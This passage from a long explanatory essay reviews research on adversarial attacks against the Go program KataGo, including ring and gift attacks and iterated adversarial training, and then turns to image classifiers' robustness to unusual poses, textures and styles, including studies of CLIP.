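This doesn't show that the channels cause the misjudgement. They might only reflect an evaluation computed elsewhere in the network, or something that usually follows from it, such as which player owns the area. Overwriting the channels, as the researchers did with Leela Zero's ladder channel, would be a stronger test. If replacing their activity on the closed ring with their activity on the broken ring made KataGo evaluate the closed ring correctly, the channels would have a causal role. Even that wouldn't show that they store a count of liberties, or that any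 total is passed around the ring more than once.

Researchers could test double counting directly by building rings of different lengths with the same small number of liberties. If the worked example is right, shorter rings should produce larger overcounts, because the totals complete more laps in the same number of layers. Very short rings would be an exception if the network has learned to recognise them separately. Researchers could then look for a channel whose activity follows this pattern and check whether changing it alters KataGo's evaluation.

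### Is convolution to blame?

Wu's explanation depends on information moving from neighbour to neighbour, so convolution was an obvious possible cause. The open-source programs known to misjudge rings all used convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably did too.

Some layers in KataGo's network are not local. In two or three of its blocks, the network computes the average and maximum of certain channels over the whole board and makes the results available at every point. The network can use these to detect that a player is far ahead or that there is a fight somewhere. But a single average doesn't show which stones belong to the same group, so the network still has to trace connections.

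The researchers who developed the ring attack also tried convolutional networks with larger patches, but this did not help. The test was imperfect because those networks learned from KataGo's old games, which contained few rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a much better test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which doesn't have to pass information from neighbour to neighbour. The new network had 16 layers, and training it took the equivalent of 563 days on one V100 graphics processor. It learned only from games between transformer networks, so it could not have copied the weakness from a convolutional player's moves.

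*Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, estimates that the resulting program was just short of superhuman with 32,768 visits per move. The program beat the professional Yilun Yang and split two games with another professional, Ryan Li. Li won the first with an opening pattern that has troubled other Go programs, and agreed to avoid it in the second.

Without further training, the original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but this adversary loses to amateurs and had trained only against convolutional networks. After fine-tuning (extra training) against the transformer, it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting by capturing a ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, so the problem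 does not depend on a ring stretching across a full-size board.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a Go program can have the weakness without a convolutional network. Convolution could still contribute to KataGo's errors, because two networks can fail on the same positions for different reasons. The experiment also doesn't refute double counting in general. Wu said in 2023 that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. A transformer can compare two distant stones in one step, but whether they belong to the same group depends on all the stones that link them. It still has to work out those connections, and it could learn a shortcut that fails on rings. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

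According to Tseng and colleagues, a separate group found in 2024 that a hybrid network, which combines convolution with transformer layers, played better than a convolutional network of similar size. The hybrid also did better on a set of ring positions, but still misjudged some of them. Architecture may therefore affect how severe the weakness is without being its only source.

KataGo's planned move to transformers, announced in 2026, could provide evidence from a much larger training run. But KataGo's developers have added ring positions to its training since December 2022, so any improvement could come from those examples rather than the new architecture. Separating the two effects would require training networks of both architectures on the same games.

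### Rare examples, or a limit of the learning method?

Convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that the cause may be self-play or deep learning more generally. In self-play, a program's only opponent has the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither has a reason to build one as a trap. The program can then learn a way of judging groups that works well against itself but fails against a player who makes rings on purpose.

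The effect of adding rings to KataGo's training fits this account. Wu reported that when a few tenths of a per cent of self-play games began with a ring already on the board, the network's predictions changed dramatically in many of these positions within two months. The network could evidently learn more about rings than ordinary games had taught it.

The hybrid network's trouble with rings suggests that the important factor is how rarely rings occur, rather than self-play. The network learned from games that people and convolutional programs had already played, not from games against itself, and rings are rare in human games too.

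Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because a human beginner can understand the danger after seeing a few examples, while the networks need far more. Even after KataGo had trained on such positions, new adversaries found rings that beat it. Something about how these networks learn makes it hard for them to generalise from the rings they have seen to slightly different ones.

Another participant in the *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* discussion described how the two causes could work together. Suppose a network has no general way to detect a ring. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to avoid them there. The attacker switches to the top right, and the network learns to avoid rings there too but forgets what it learned about the first corner. It can't avoid rings everywhere, because it would then lose ordinary games. This is a thought experiment, but it shows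 why evidence that self-play is a cause doesn't rule out the network's design as another, or the reverse.

The most plausible explanation on this evidence is that rings were too rare for training to correct a shortcut for judging groups, and that these networks don't readily replace such a shortcut with a general method. How the shortcut works inside the networks is much less certain, including whether it literally counts liberties or eyes twice.

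### Why looking ahead doesn't solve the problem

Search could in principle correct any of these errors, because examining every continuation to the end would reveal the capture of the ring, whatever the network estimated. But the network also determines which continuations the search examines first.

Wu notes that when all moves have the same estimated value, KataGo's formula divides its visits roughly in proportion to the policy network's probabilities. A ring game is close to this case, because KataGo's estimates are above 99% for almost every move. If the policy network gave the move that saves the ring a probability of one in a thousand, a search of 4,096 visits would try it about four times. Those visits would also return estimates near 99%, so they would not lead the search to favour the saving move.

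The search must therefore discover that the other moves lose by finding the opponent's winning sequence. But it uses the same network to predict the opponent's moves, and if that network doesn't detect the threat, it may give those moves low probabilities too. More visits help because some of them reach the capture, where the result no longer depends on the network's judgement of the ring. But the number of possible continuations grows so fast with depth that many more visits may extend the search by only a few moves.

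The search also can't use simple facts that a person would use, such as the number of liberties an attacker must fill. Cohen argues in *The weakness of AI Go programs* that a human works out a local fight once and then revises their judgement of the whole board. In a Go program, the search uses the network's evaluations but can't change how the network evaluates the next position. The essay reports no experiment, but the inefficiency it identifies is real. If an attacker must fill six liberties in any order, a person needs only to count to six. There are 720 possible orders, and even a search that recognises when two orders lead to the same board has 64 combinations of filled and empty points to consider, before it includes any moves elsewhere.

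Search wastes effort on ladders in the same way. With enough visits, it can work out a ladder in one continuation, but it has to work it out again in the next, even if nothing relevant has changed.

Self-play training feeds the results of the search back into the network. This could gradually correct how the network evaluates rings, but only if the training games contain enough of them.

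## Can training remove the weakness?

KataGo's developers have been putting rings into its training games since December 2022. If KataGo lost to rings only because its earlier training games contained so few of them, this should remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues tested networks from this training and also tried a more intensive method, in which a program trains against a series of new attackers. Both methods stopped the attacks that the program had trained on, but neither stopped new attackers trained against the improved program.

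### What would count as a robust Go program?

Every program loses sometimes, so a definition of robustness has to separate acceptable losses from unacceptable ones. Tseng and colleagues use three definitions.

A program is human-robust if it never makes a game-losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In the test, an all-knowing observer can hand some of the program's decisions to a human player. The observer chooses which ones because a person could hardly guess in advance when a superhuman program was about to go wrong. The program fails if the human would consistently and intentionally turn a loss into a win. Losing to a much stronger opponent doesn't count against it, because the human would lose too. The win must be intentional, so lucky habits don't count. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can remove stones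 an attacker needs, and the beginners would lose that protection as soon as they learned to play better.

Training-compute robustness measures how much computing an attacker needs. For a program π that uses a fixed amount of computing per move, it is

R_p(π) = the lowest training cost of any adversary that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computing per move than π does. With p = 0.5, the adversary has to win half its games. Repeating π's own training would achieve this, since two equally good programs each win half the time, so R_0.5 is never higher than the cost of training π. Researchers can only find upper limits on R. A successful attack shows that the true cost is no higher than what they spent, but a failed attack doesn't show that no cheap one exists.

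Inference-compute robustness measures how well extra search corrects a program's errors, using the rate at which its results against an adversary improve as it gets more search visits. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also had the program play a copy of itself, increasing the program's visits while keeping the copy's fixed. If extra visits help much less against the adversary than against the copy, search is not efficiently correcting the errors that the adversary exploits.

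### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo's developers chose a defence called positional adversarial training, which changes where some self-play games begin. They wrote positions by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy, and started 0.08% of self-play games from them. As online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added positions with those, and the share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

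The original adversary eventually stopped winning, though this took several hundred million training steps. Researchers then gave it extra training against newer KataGo networks, and it started winning again:

| KataGo network | Time spent training on ring positions | KataGo's visits | Games won by a ring adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
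| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network faced a different adversary, so the rising percentages after May 2023 don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits won only 35% of games against the December 2023 network, which it had not trained against.

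To attack the December 2023 network, Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, regularly replacing its opponent with KataGo's latest network. This adversary almost always builds the same shape inside the ring. The researchers suspect that the defence blocked many other versions of the attack and left only a narrow one that worked reliably.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training data. The adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 one. Tseng and colleagues then went back to the adversary from May 2023 and trained it against the May 2024 network for just 293 GPU-days. The new adversary builds larger, more elongated rings and wins most of its games even at 65,536 visits. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training to save compute.

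Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original ring attack, also learned these versions. The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* reports that he failed more than 20 times with the narrow version before he beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He won by disguising the final threat with a move that filled a liberty of the ring and also threatened to cut off a valuable group of stones attached to it. KataGo gave up the attached stones and played elsewhere when it could still have saved the ring and the game. He found the attack with larger rings easier, beating the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

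### An attack that gives KataGo nothing to surround

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses other than rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. The new adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 they estimate KataGo needs for superhuman play. Training the adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

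The method is called the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. Without such a rule, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. In this invented example, KataGo plays Black, and three neighbouring points lie in a row. White stones occupy all the other points around the left and middle points, and black stones occupy those around the right-hand point.

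```
Before the gift                        · ● ·
KataGo adds a second stone             ● ● ·
The adversary captures both stones     · · ○
KataGo's recapture (forbidden)         · ● ·
```

KataGo may not recapture, because that would restore the original position. The gift would have been pointless even if recapturing were legal. The adversary can now make an eye in the space it has gained, which may bring a dead group back to life. KataGo could have prevented this by connecting its stone on the right-hand point.

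*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and repeated the offer several times. The adversary then made an eye elsewhere in the same group, so KataGo's offer at move 344 gave the group a second eye and saved it. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

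In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong summary of the research, KataGo's developer guessed that the network overgeneralises from positions where the shape used in the gift attack is harmless. The shape appears fairly often in normal games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the version of the superko rule in force makes no difference in more than 99.9% of all positions. When he changed the superko rule in positions with this shape, the network's predictions stayed the same. KataGo's input does mark the moves that superko forbids, but only for the current board, and in the gift attack the ban arises only after the gift and the capture.

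The gift attack therefore exploits a different kind of unfamiliarity from the ring attack. KataGo rarely encounters large rings at all. It has encountered the gift shape many times, but rarely together with a sequence of moves that makes superko decide the game. A detector that looked for unusual arrangements of stones might miss the gift attack.

The mistake comes only two or three moves before the damage, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. The adversary did much worse when KataGo had more visits. Pelrine carried out the attack against KataGo at one visit, but several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. After the developers added gift positions to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

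### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-written positions cover only known attacks, so Tseng and colleagues tested iterated adversarial training, which automates both attack and defence. They began with the June 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original ring adversary. In each round, the victim trained against the latest adversary until its results stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. They repeated this nine times.

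During training, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and 82% against itself. The self-play games were meant to preserve its general strength. In preliminary experiments, playing too few of them often made the victim much weaker, while playing too many slowed its progress against the adversary.

In each round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the current adversary when given 256 visits. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these adversaries play very badly by normal standards, and it remained vulnerable when it had only a few visits.

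Tseng and colleagues then trained a ninth adversary against the final victim, without training the victim any further. This adversary won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all its predecessors took 26% as much compute as training the victim.

Every adversary in the series attacked rings, but in different ways. One built a very large group inside the ring, and several later ones built small groups. Others arranged the inner stones so that the players could take turns recapturing single stones. The last one settled on a compact diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the victim had to learn each version largely separately.

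The ninth adversary had trained alongside the victims, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim. One started from the same early version as the gift adversary and still learned to attack rings. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after less than 5% as much training as the victim.

This adversary exploits the bamboo joint, a normally reliable shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of two empty points. The opponent can't cut the pairs apart, because if it plays on one empty point, the owner connects on the other. The adversary gets the victim to build a large ring that includes several of these joints, surrounds the ring, and then threatens to cut one joint. The victim connects, as it would in an ordinary game, and the adversary captures the entire ring on the next move.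 The victim could have saved the ring by capturing some of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

More search largely stops this attack. According to the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, its win rate drops from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The other new adversary, which passes on its first few moves, drops from 91% to 5% over the same range.

The nine rounds also made the victim weaker at ordinary Go. When both had 4,096 visits, the original June 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games, which is a gap of about 115 points by the usual Elo formula. Some of the loss may be because Tseng and colleagues switched off many of KataGo's normal training features to simplify the experiment.

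### Why doesn't one defence cover the next attack?

A defender can stop a known attack with little compute. In the second round, the victim needed 16 GPU-days to learn to beat an adversary that had taken 238 GPU-days to train. Over all nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, or 18 times as much. If attackers had to keep using the same method, defenders would have a large advantage.

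In these experiments, however, the attacker could always study the finished program and look for a ring that the program still misjudged. The defence failed because it did not extend to rings the program had never trained on.

KataGo's developer attributes the failure to the enormous variety of rings. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists some of the ways they differ. The ring may have a large eye, a small eye or none. Its stones may be solidly or loosely connected. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both. His list also includes a few yes-or-no features, such as whether there is another ring inside the first. Together, these differences give about 700 combinations, before counting the size of the ring or the liberties of each group.

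Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but he believes what the network learns from them doesn't carry over well enough to rings. An adversary can then find one of the many remaining errors more or less by chance and specialise in exploiting it.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule that doesn't carry over. Some eyes are false, meaning they look like eyes but don't help a group survive. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. This usually works, but a group that loops back on itself, known as a two-headed dragon, can live with two eyes that count as false under this rule. People also find the shape confusing at first.

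There are so many kinds of ring that KataGo can learn to judge some correctly and still misjudge others. By May 2024, extra training examples had corrected its judgement of many ring positions, but an adversary could still find others that it got wrong.

### How much harder did attacks become?

The defences protected against more than a few memorised games. The later adversaries won 27% to 56% of games at 65,536 visits, whereas the original adversary won 72% against the undefended network even at ten million visits. The two adversaries that trained only against the victim from the last of the nine rounds almost never won at 4,096 visits.

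Attackers also needed more computing power in absolute terms. Including all earlier stages of training, the original adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days, the one that beat the May 2024 network about 3,700, and the ninth in the series about 7,300.

However, the adversaries needed only a small fraction of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues put the original adversary at 10% of KataGo's training compute, lower than the earlier estimate of 14% because they use a higher figure for KataGo. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network took only 9%, because KataGo had trained for much longer by then. An attacker who already had the May 2023 adversary would need only the final 293 GPU-days of training, or about 0.7% of KataGo's total.

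It is also hard to tell when an attack has reached its limit. The adversary that exploits bamboo joints won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, faster progress than the original adversary made against the undefended KataGo. It then levelled off, and after 1,401 GPU-days it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. But the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly began to win at high visits. The ninth adversary shows that the final victim can lose to rings at high visits, so the weaker results of the other two don't mean that the victim had become safe.

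None of the defended programs is human-robust, because they still lose to attacks that an amateur could beat. An amateur could beat the ring attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time, and could beat the gift attack by not offering the stones. A second standard is that a program should need no more extra search to recover from an attack than to beat a copy of itself. The programs failed this standard against the strongest adversaries and met it reasonably well only against weaker attacks, such as the gift attack.

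### What might work better?

Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Producing the attacks takes the most resources, so they recommend looking for more efficient methods. One possibility is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activity inside the network directly instead of searching for a whole game that would cause the same error. It is not yet known whether these disturbances would resemble real ring positions closely enough.

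They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play with another training method. One option, PSRO, builds a population of strategies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the earlier ones. Another, used by the Stratego program DeepNash, is designed to approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Either method might discover rings without human help. However, a PSRO population would probably need some members trained only to exploit the others. If every member learned to play good Go, rings might remain as rare as they are in self-play.

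A third proposal is to let the program keep learning while people use it. KataGo recovered from one ring attack and the gift attack between December 2023 and May 2024, which suggests that such updates could work against a known method. But KataGo's developers had to add the positions by hand, and the improvement took months, during which an attacker could have won many games. Frequent updates alone would not be enough. The adversary that beat the December 2023 network had trained against a succession of new KataGo networks, and it kept up because none of them had yet trained on examples of its attack.

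### Where does KataGo stand in 2026?

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some combination of a large ring and other factors will still cause an error. The interview is undated and may be older than KataGo's latest networks.

Those networks differ considerably from the ones that Tseng and colleagues attacked. In May 2024, KataGo's developers introduced a larger convolutional network, which Tseng's team left out because supporting it would have required changes to their software. KataGo 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version to support transformers. On 25 August, the developers announced on KataGo's training site that self-play was about to switch to them. By 15 September, they reported that training was fast and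 healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems.

A transformer is now the highest-rated network in the run. These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they are weak evidence of how well a network handles rings. The network that lost 97% of its games to the original adversary was also among the strongest of its time. There are no tests against ring or gift attacks in the update log.

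No published study seems to have trained an adversary against a KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so KataGo's present robustness is unmeasured. The new networks may well misjudge fewer rings, especially if the developers have continued to add examples. But the change of architecture alone is no reason to expect immunity, because the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also lost to a ring adversary.

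To measure the robustness of the latest KataGo network, researchers would have to train a new adversary against it, because replaying the old attacks would show only whether KataGo has learned to stop them. Training an adversary against the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days, which is a rough guide to the compute needed, though each training game could take more compute if the latest network is larger.

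## How do image recognition systems cope with unfamiliar views and styles?

Image classifiers can get pictures wrong even without a deliberate attack. In 2018, a classifier could misidentify a school bus just because it was turned on its side.

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's photographs, on pictures of 3D computer models. The models were of 30 objects found around traffic, including buses, cabs and traffic lights, each shown against a plain background. From ordinary angles, the network identified 83% of the objects correctly, slightly more than its 77% on real photographs. When the researchers turned each object at random and moved it to a random place in front of the camera, the network got only 3% of the pictures right for the median object.

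The 3% figure probably understates the network's ability. Some of the random positions made the object tiny or put it so close that only part of it fit in the picture, and there is no human score for comparison. In a second test, which is harder to dismiss, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one setting at a time. Tilting an object by about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

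Two other networks trained on ImageNet also misclassified nearly all of the images that Inception-v3 got wrong most confidently. Part of the reason may be that photographers mostly take pictures of buses upright and from a convenient distance. Alcorn and colleagues tried adversarial training on the random poses with an older network, AlexNet. Its error rate fell from almost 100% to 7% on the objects it trained on, but was still 89% on seven other objects. KataGo similarly learned its examples of rings far better than the general rule.

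### Texture against outline

Turning a bus on its side changes the view but leaves its surface the same. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) changed the surface and kept the outline. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, because a network also processes each image in one quick pass.

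Researchers usually summarise the results of this test as a shape bias:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the outline ("cat"), and N_texture is the number that match the surface ("elephant"). People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 22.1%, and AlexNet scored 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried silhouettes and edge drawings, which people recognised much better than the networks did. But a network could fail on a silhouette because it needs texture, or because a silhouette looks nothing like a photograph. The repainted images look more like photographs and contain both shape and texture cues, so the network's answer shows which cue it followed.

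The formula for shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture in an image. A network that gives 300 shape answers and 100 texture answers to 1,000 images has a shape bias of 75%, and so does one that gives 30 and 10. A network can therefore have a high shape bias even if it identifies the shape or texture in very few images.

### A shortcut, step by step

A network that recognises elephants by their skin has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers in training but depends on something other than what makes the object an elephant. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) is about such rules. Backgrounds can also provide shortcuts, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes networks that label the same object differently when its surroundings change.

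Geirhos and colleagues showed how well a shortcut can work using BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small patches of an image. BagNet-9 is limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, or 81 of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a typical input. It can't relate an elephant's trunk to its legs. The researchers also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. The table gives the percentage of images for which the right label was among a network's top five out of 1,000:

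| Network | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on repainted images | Trained and tested on repainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 |
| BagNet-33 (33-by-33 patches) | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 |

BagNet-9, which uses only small patches of an image, does surprisingly well on ordinary photographs, so a network can achieve most of the usual accuracy on them without combining distant parts of an object. On repainted images, this method is nearly useless. ResNet-50 is not limited to small patches, but it also does badly on repainted images if it has trained only on photographs. When it trains on repainted images, its accuracy on them reaches 79%, and its shape bias rises from 22% to 81%. ResNet-50 is therefore able to use outlines, but it can learn to classify ordinary photographs without relying on them much.

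Without further training, the network trained on repainted images put the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. It was also more accurate than the original network on almost every kind of distorted image that Geirhos and colleagues tried, except blurred ones.

### Is it really texture?

Seven years later, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, disputed the main conclusion. They suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured how much people and networks relied on each, instead of forcing a choice between conflicting cues. By this measure, convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. But systems for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and systems for medical images relied more on colour.

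Other researchers have found faults in the repainted images. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples in which the supposed texture contains recognisable outlines of the object it came from, so a network that answers "elephant" may be responding to shape. Style transfer also covers the background with the misleading texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images did. The networks had not changed, so part of their low score must come from the test.

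These objections make the 22% a poor measure of how much ResNet-50 has learned about shape. They are weaker evidence against the broader finding that such networks depend heavily on small details. Burgert and colleagues still describe the networks as relying on local features, and a small patch can hold part of an outline as well as part of a texture. The BagNet results also don't depend on the disputed images.

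### Tests made from real pictures

Other tests from this period used pictures that people had drawn or photographed. ImageNet-Sketch (2019) contains sketches of ImageNet's categories, and ImageNet-R (2020) contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures. ObjectNet (2019) shows everyday objects from unusual camera angles and in unusual positions. The backgrounds also vary, so a network can't rely on a kitchen setting to identify a pan.

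A raw score on such a test is hard to interpret, because a network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on the unfamiliar pictures too. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore compared 204 models and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the shifted test from its accuracy on the ordinary one. The effective robustness of a model f is whatever it achieves beyond that prediction:

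effective robustness(f) = shifted accuracy(f) − β(ordinary accuracy(f))

For example, a standard ImageNet model that gets 68% of ordinary photographs right should get about 14% of ImageNet-Sketch right. A model with the same score on photographs that gets 45% of the sketches right has an effective robustness of about 31 percentage points.

Effective robustness can rise even if a model gets worse. If a change to its training lowers ordinary accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy only a little, the model moves further above the curve. The study therefore also measures relative robustness, the direct gain in shifted accuracy from a change to training. It found few models that improved on both measures, and none that improved on both by much.

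### Why did CLIP do so much better?

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI system that learned from 400 million pictures with accompanying text, mostly from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and the text belong together. To classify a picture, a user writes a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the closest match without needing any training on ImageNet's labels.

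CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75% compared with ImageNet models. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) describes the largest version as the first model of its kind with robustness comparable to people's across many of these tests. But CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, including its training images, its use of captions and its training method.

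*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested whether captions explain CLIP's robustness by training CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with their original text. These models were no more robust than classifiers trained on the same photographs with plain labels, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. This suggests that CLIP's robustness comes mainly from the choice of training pictures. Captions may still help. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, found that CLIP outperformed ordinary classifiers when both learned from the same varied mixture of styles.

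If CLIP's training images explain its success, their variety could have taught it to recognise objects in styles it had not been trained on. Alternatively, the web could have supplied so many sketches and paintings that these styles were well represented in the training data.

### Removing the lookalikes

OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data, so researchers use LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web pictures with text, instead. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's own training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates, but only 35% of those without a close counterpart.

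To test whether CLIP recognises sketches because it trained on similar pictures, researchers removed the closest matches from its training data and retrained it from scratch. For each test sketch, they deleted every web picture that was more similar to it than the closest picture in ImageNet's training set, so the remaining data resembled the sketches no more closely than ImageNet did. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained on ImageNet with the same accuracy on ordinary images would get about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

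Removing pictures from LAION that resembled ObjectNet's hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet, which fell from 44.0% to 43.7%. There was little to remove, because few LAION pictures were more similar to ObjectNet's than ImageNet's were.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged an important gap in the experiment. If the test picture was a sketch of a dog, they removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but kept sketches of other animals. CLIP might still have learned what sketches look like from those, and what dogs look like from photographs.

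### Removing the whole style

A year later, some of the same researchers tried to remove every rendition (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on most of these labels to sort the rest. At least 16 million of 200 million pictures were renditions, and the 2023 experiment had left about 11 million of them in place.

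Researchers trained one CLIP model on 57 million pictures classified as natural and another on 57 million random pictures from the same collection. They also cleaned the tests, several of which mixed photographs with renditions, such as drawings and paintings. The natural-only model got 39.7% of photographs right, slightly more than the other model's 37.0%, but only 17.8% of renditions, compared with 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the natural pictures with renditions raised its score on renditions to 40.8%, with almost no loss on photographs.

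The gap was similar when they trained on as few as 4 million pictures, so more photographs alone would probably not close it. They conclude that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles.

That claim is a little too strong. Guessing would score below 1% on these tests, which have hundreds of categories, so a score of 17.8% means the network learned something about drawings from photographs. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But the 17.8% may overstate what the natural-only model learned from photographs alone. The filter for natural pictures was set so that about 98% of those it accepted really were natural, and the other 2% of 57 million is over a million pictures, some of which may be renditions.

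The two experiments are compatible. To recognise a sketch, CLIP needs to have seen drawings of some kind, but not a close copy of that sketch.

### Can other styles stand in for the missing one?

Kempf and colleagues tested the cases in between. They trained small CLIP models on photographs combined with clip art, paintings and other styles, and controlled which objects appeared in each style. All the models then had to recognise the same set of sketched objects:

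| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the other possible answers | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that were not possible answers | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches that include the tested objects | 44.3 |

Training image recognition systems on objects in several styles helps them with a style that is missing from training, but it closes less than half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%.

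The third row is lower than the second, even though those models were trained on some sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected another shortcut. If training includes sketches of cats but none of dogs, a model can learn that a sketch is probably a cat, and will then label a sketch of a dog as a cat. The fourth row supports this explanation, because the sketches used there could not have biased the models towards any of the wrong answers.

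Training on a variety of styles barely helped models recognise one style, the quick doodles in a collection called Quickdraw. Kempf and colleagues found that the models used largely different internal features for doodles than for other styles. A heart made of Go stones is more like a doodle than a painting, so the failure with doodles is more relevant to that case than the success with sketches.

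### Distortions that are new even to web-scale models

Blur and noise used to be good tests of unfamiliar input, but the web is full of blurred and noisy pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six distortions that should be very rare online. One covers the picture with patches of other images, like stickers. Another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third replaces small tiles of it with other pictures of similar colour.

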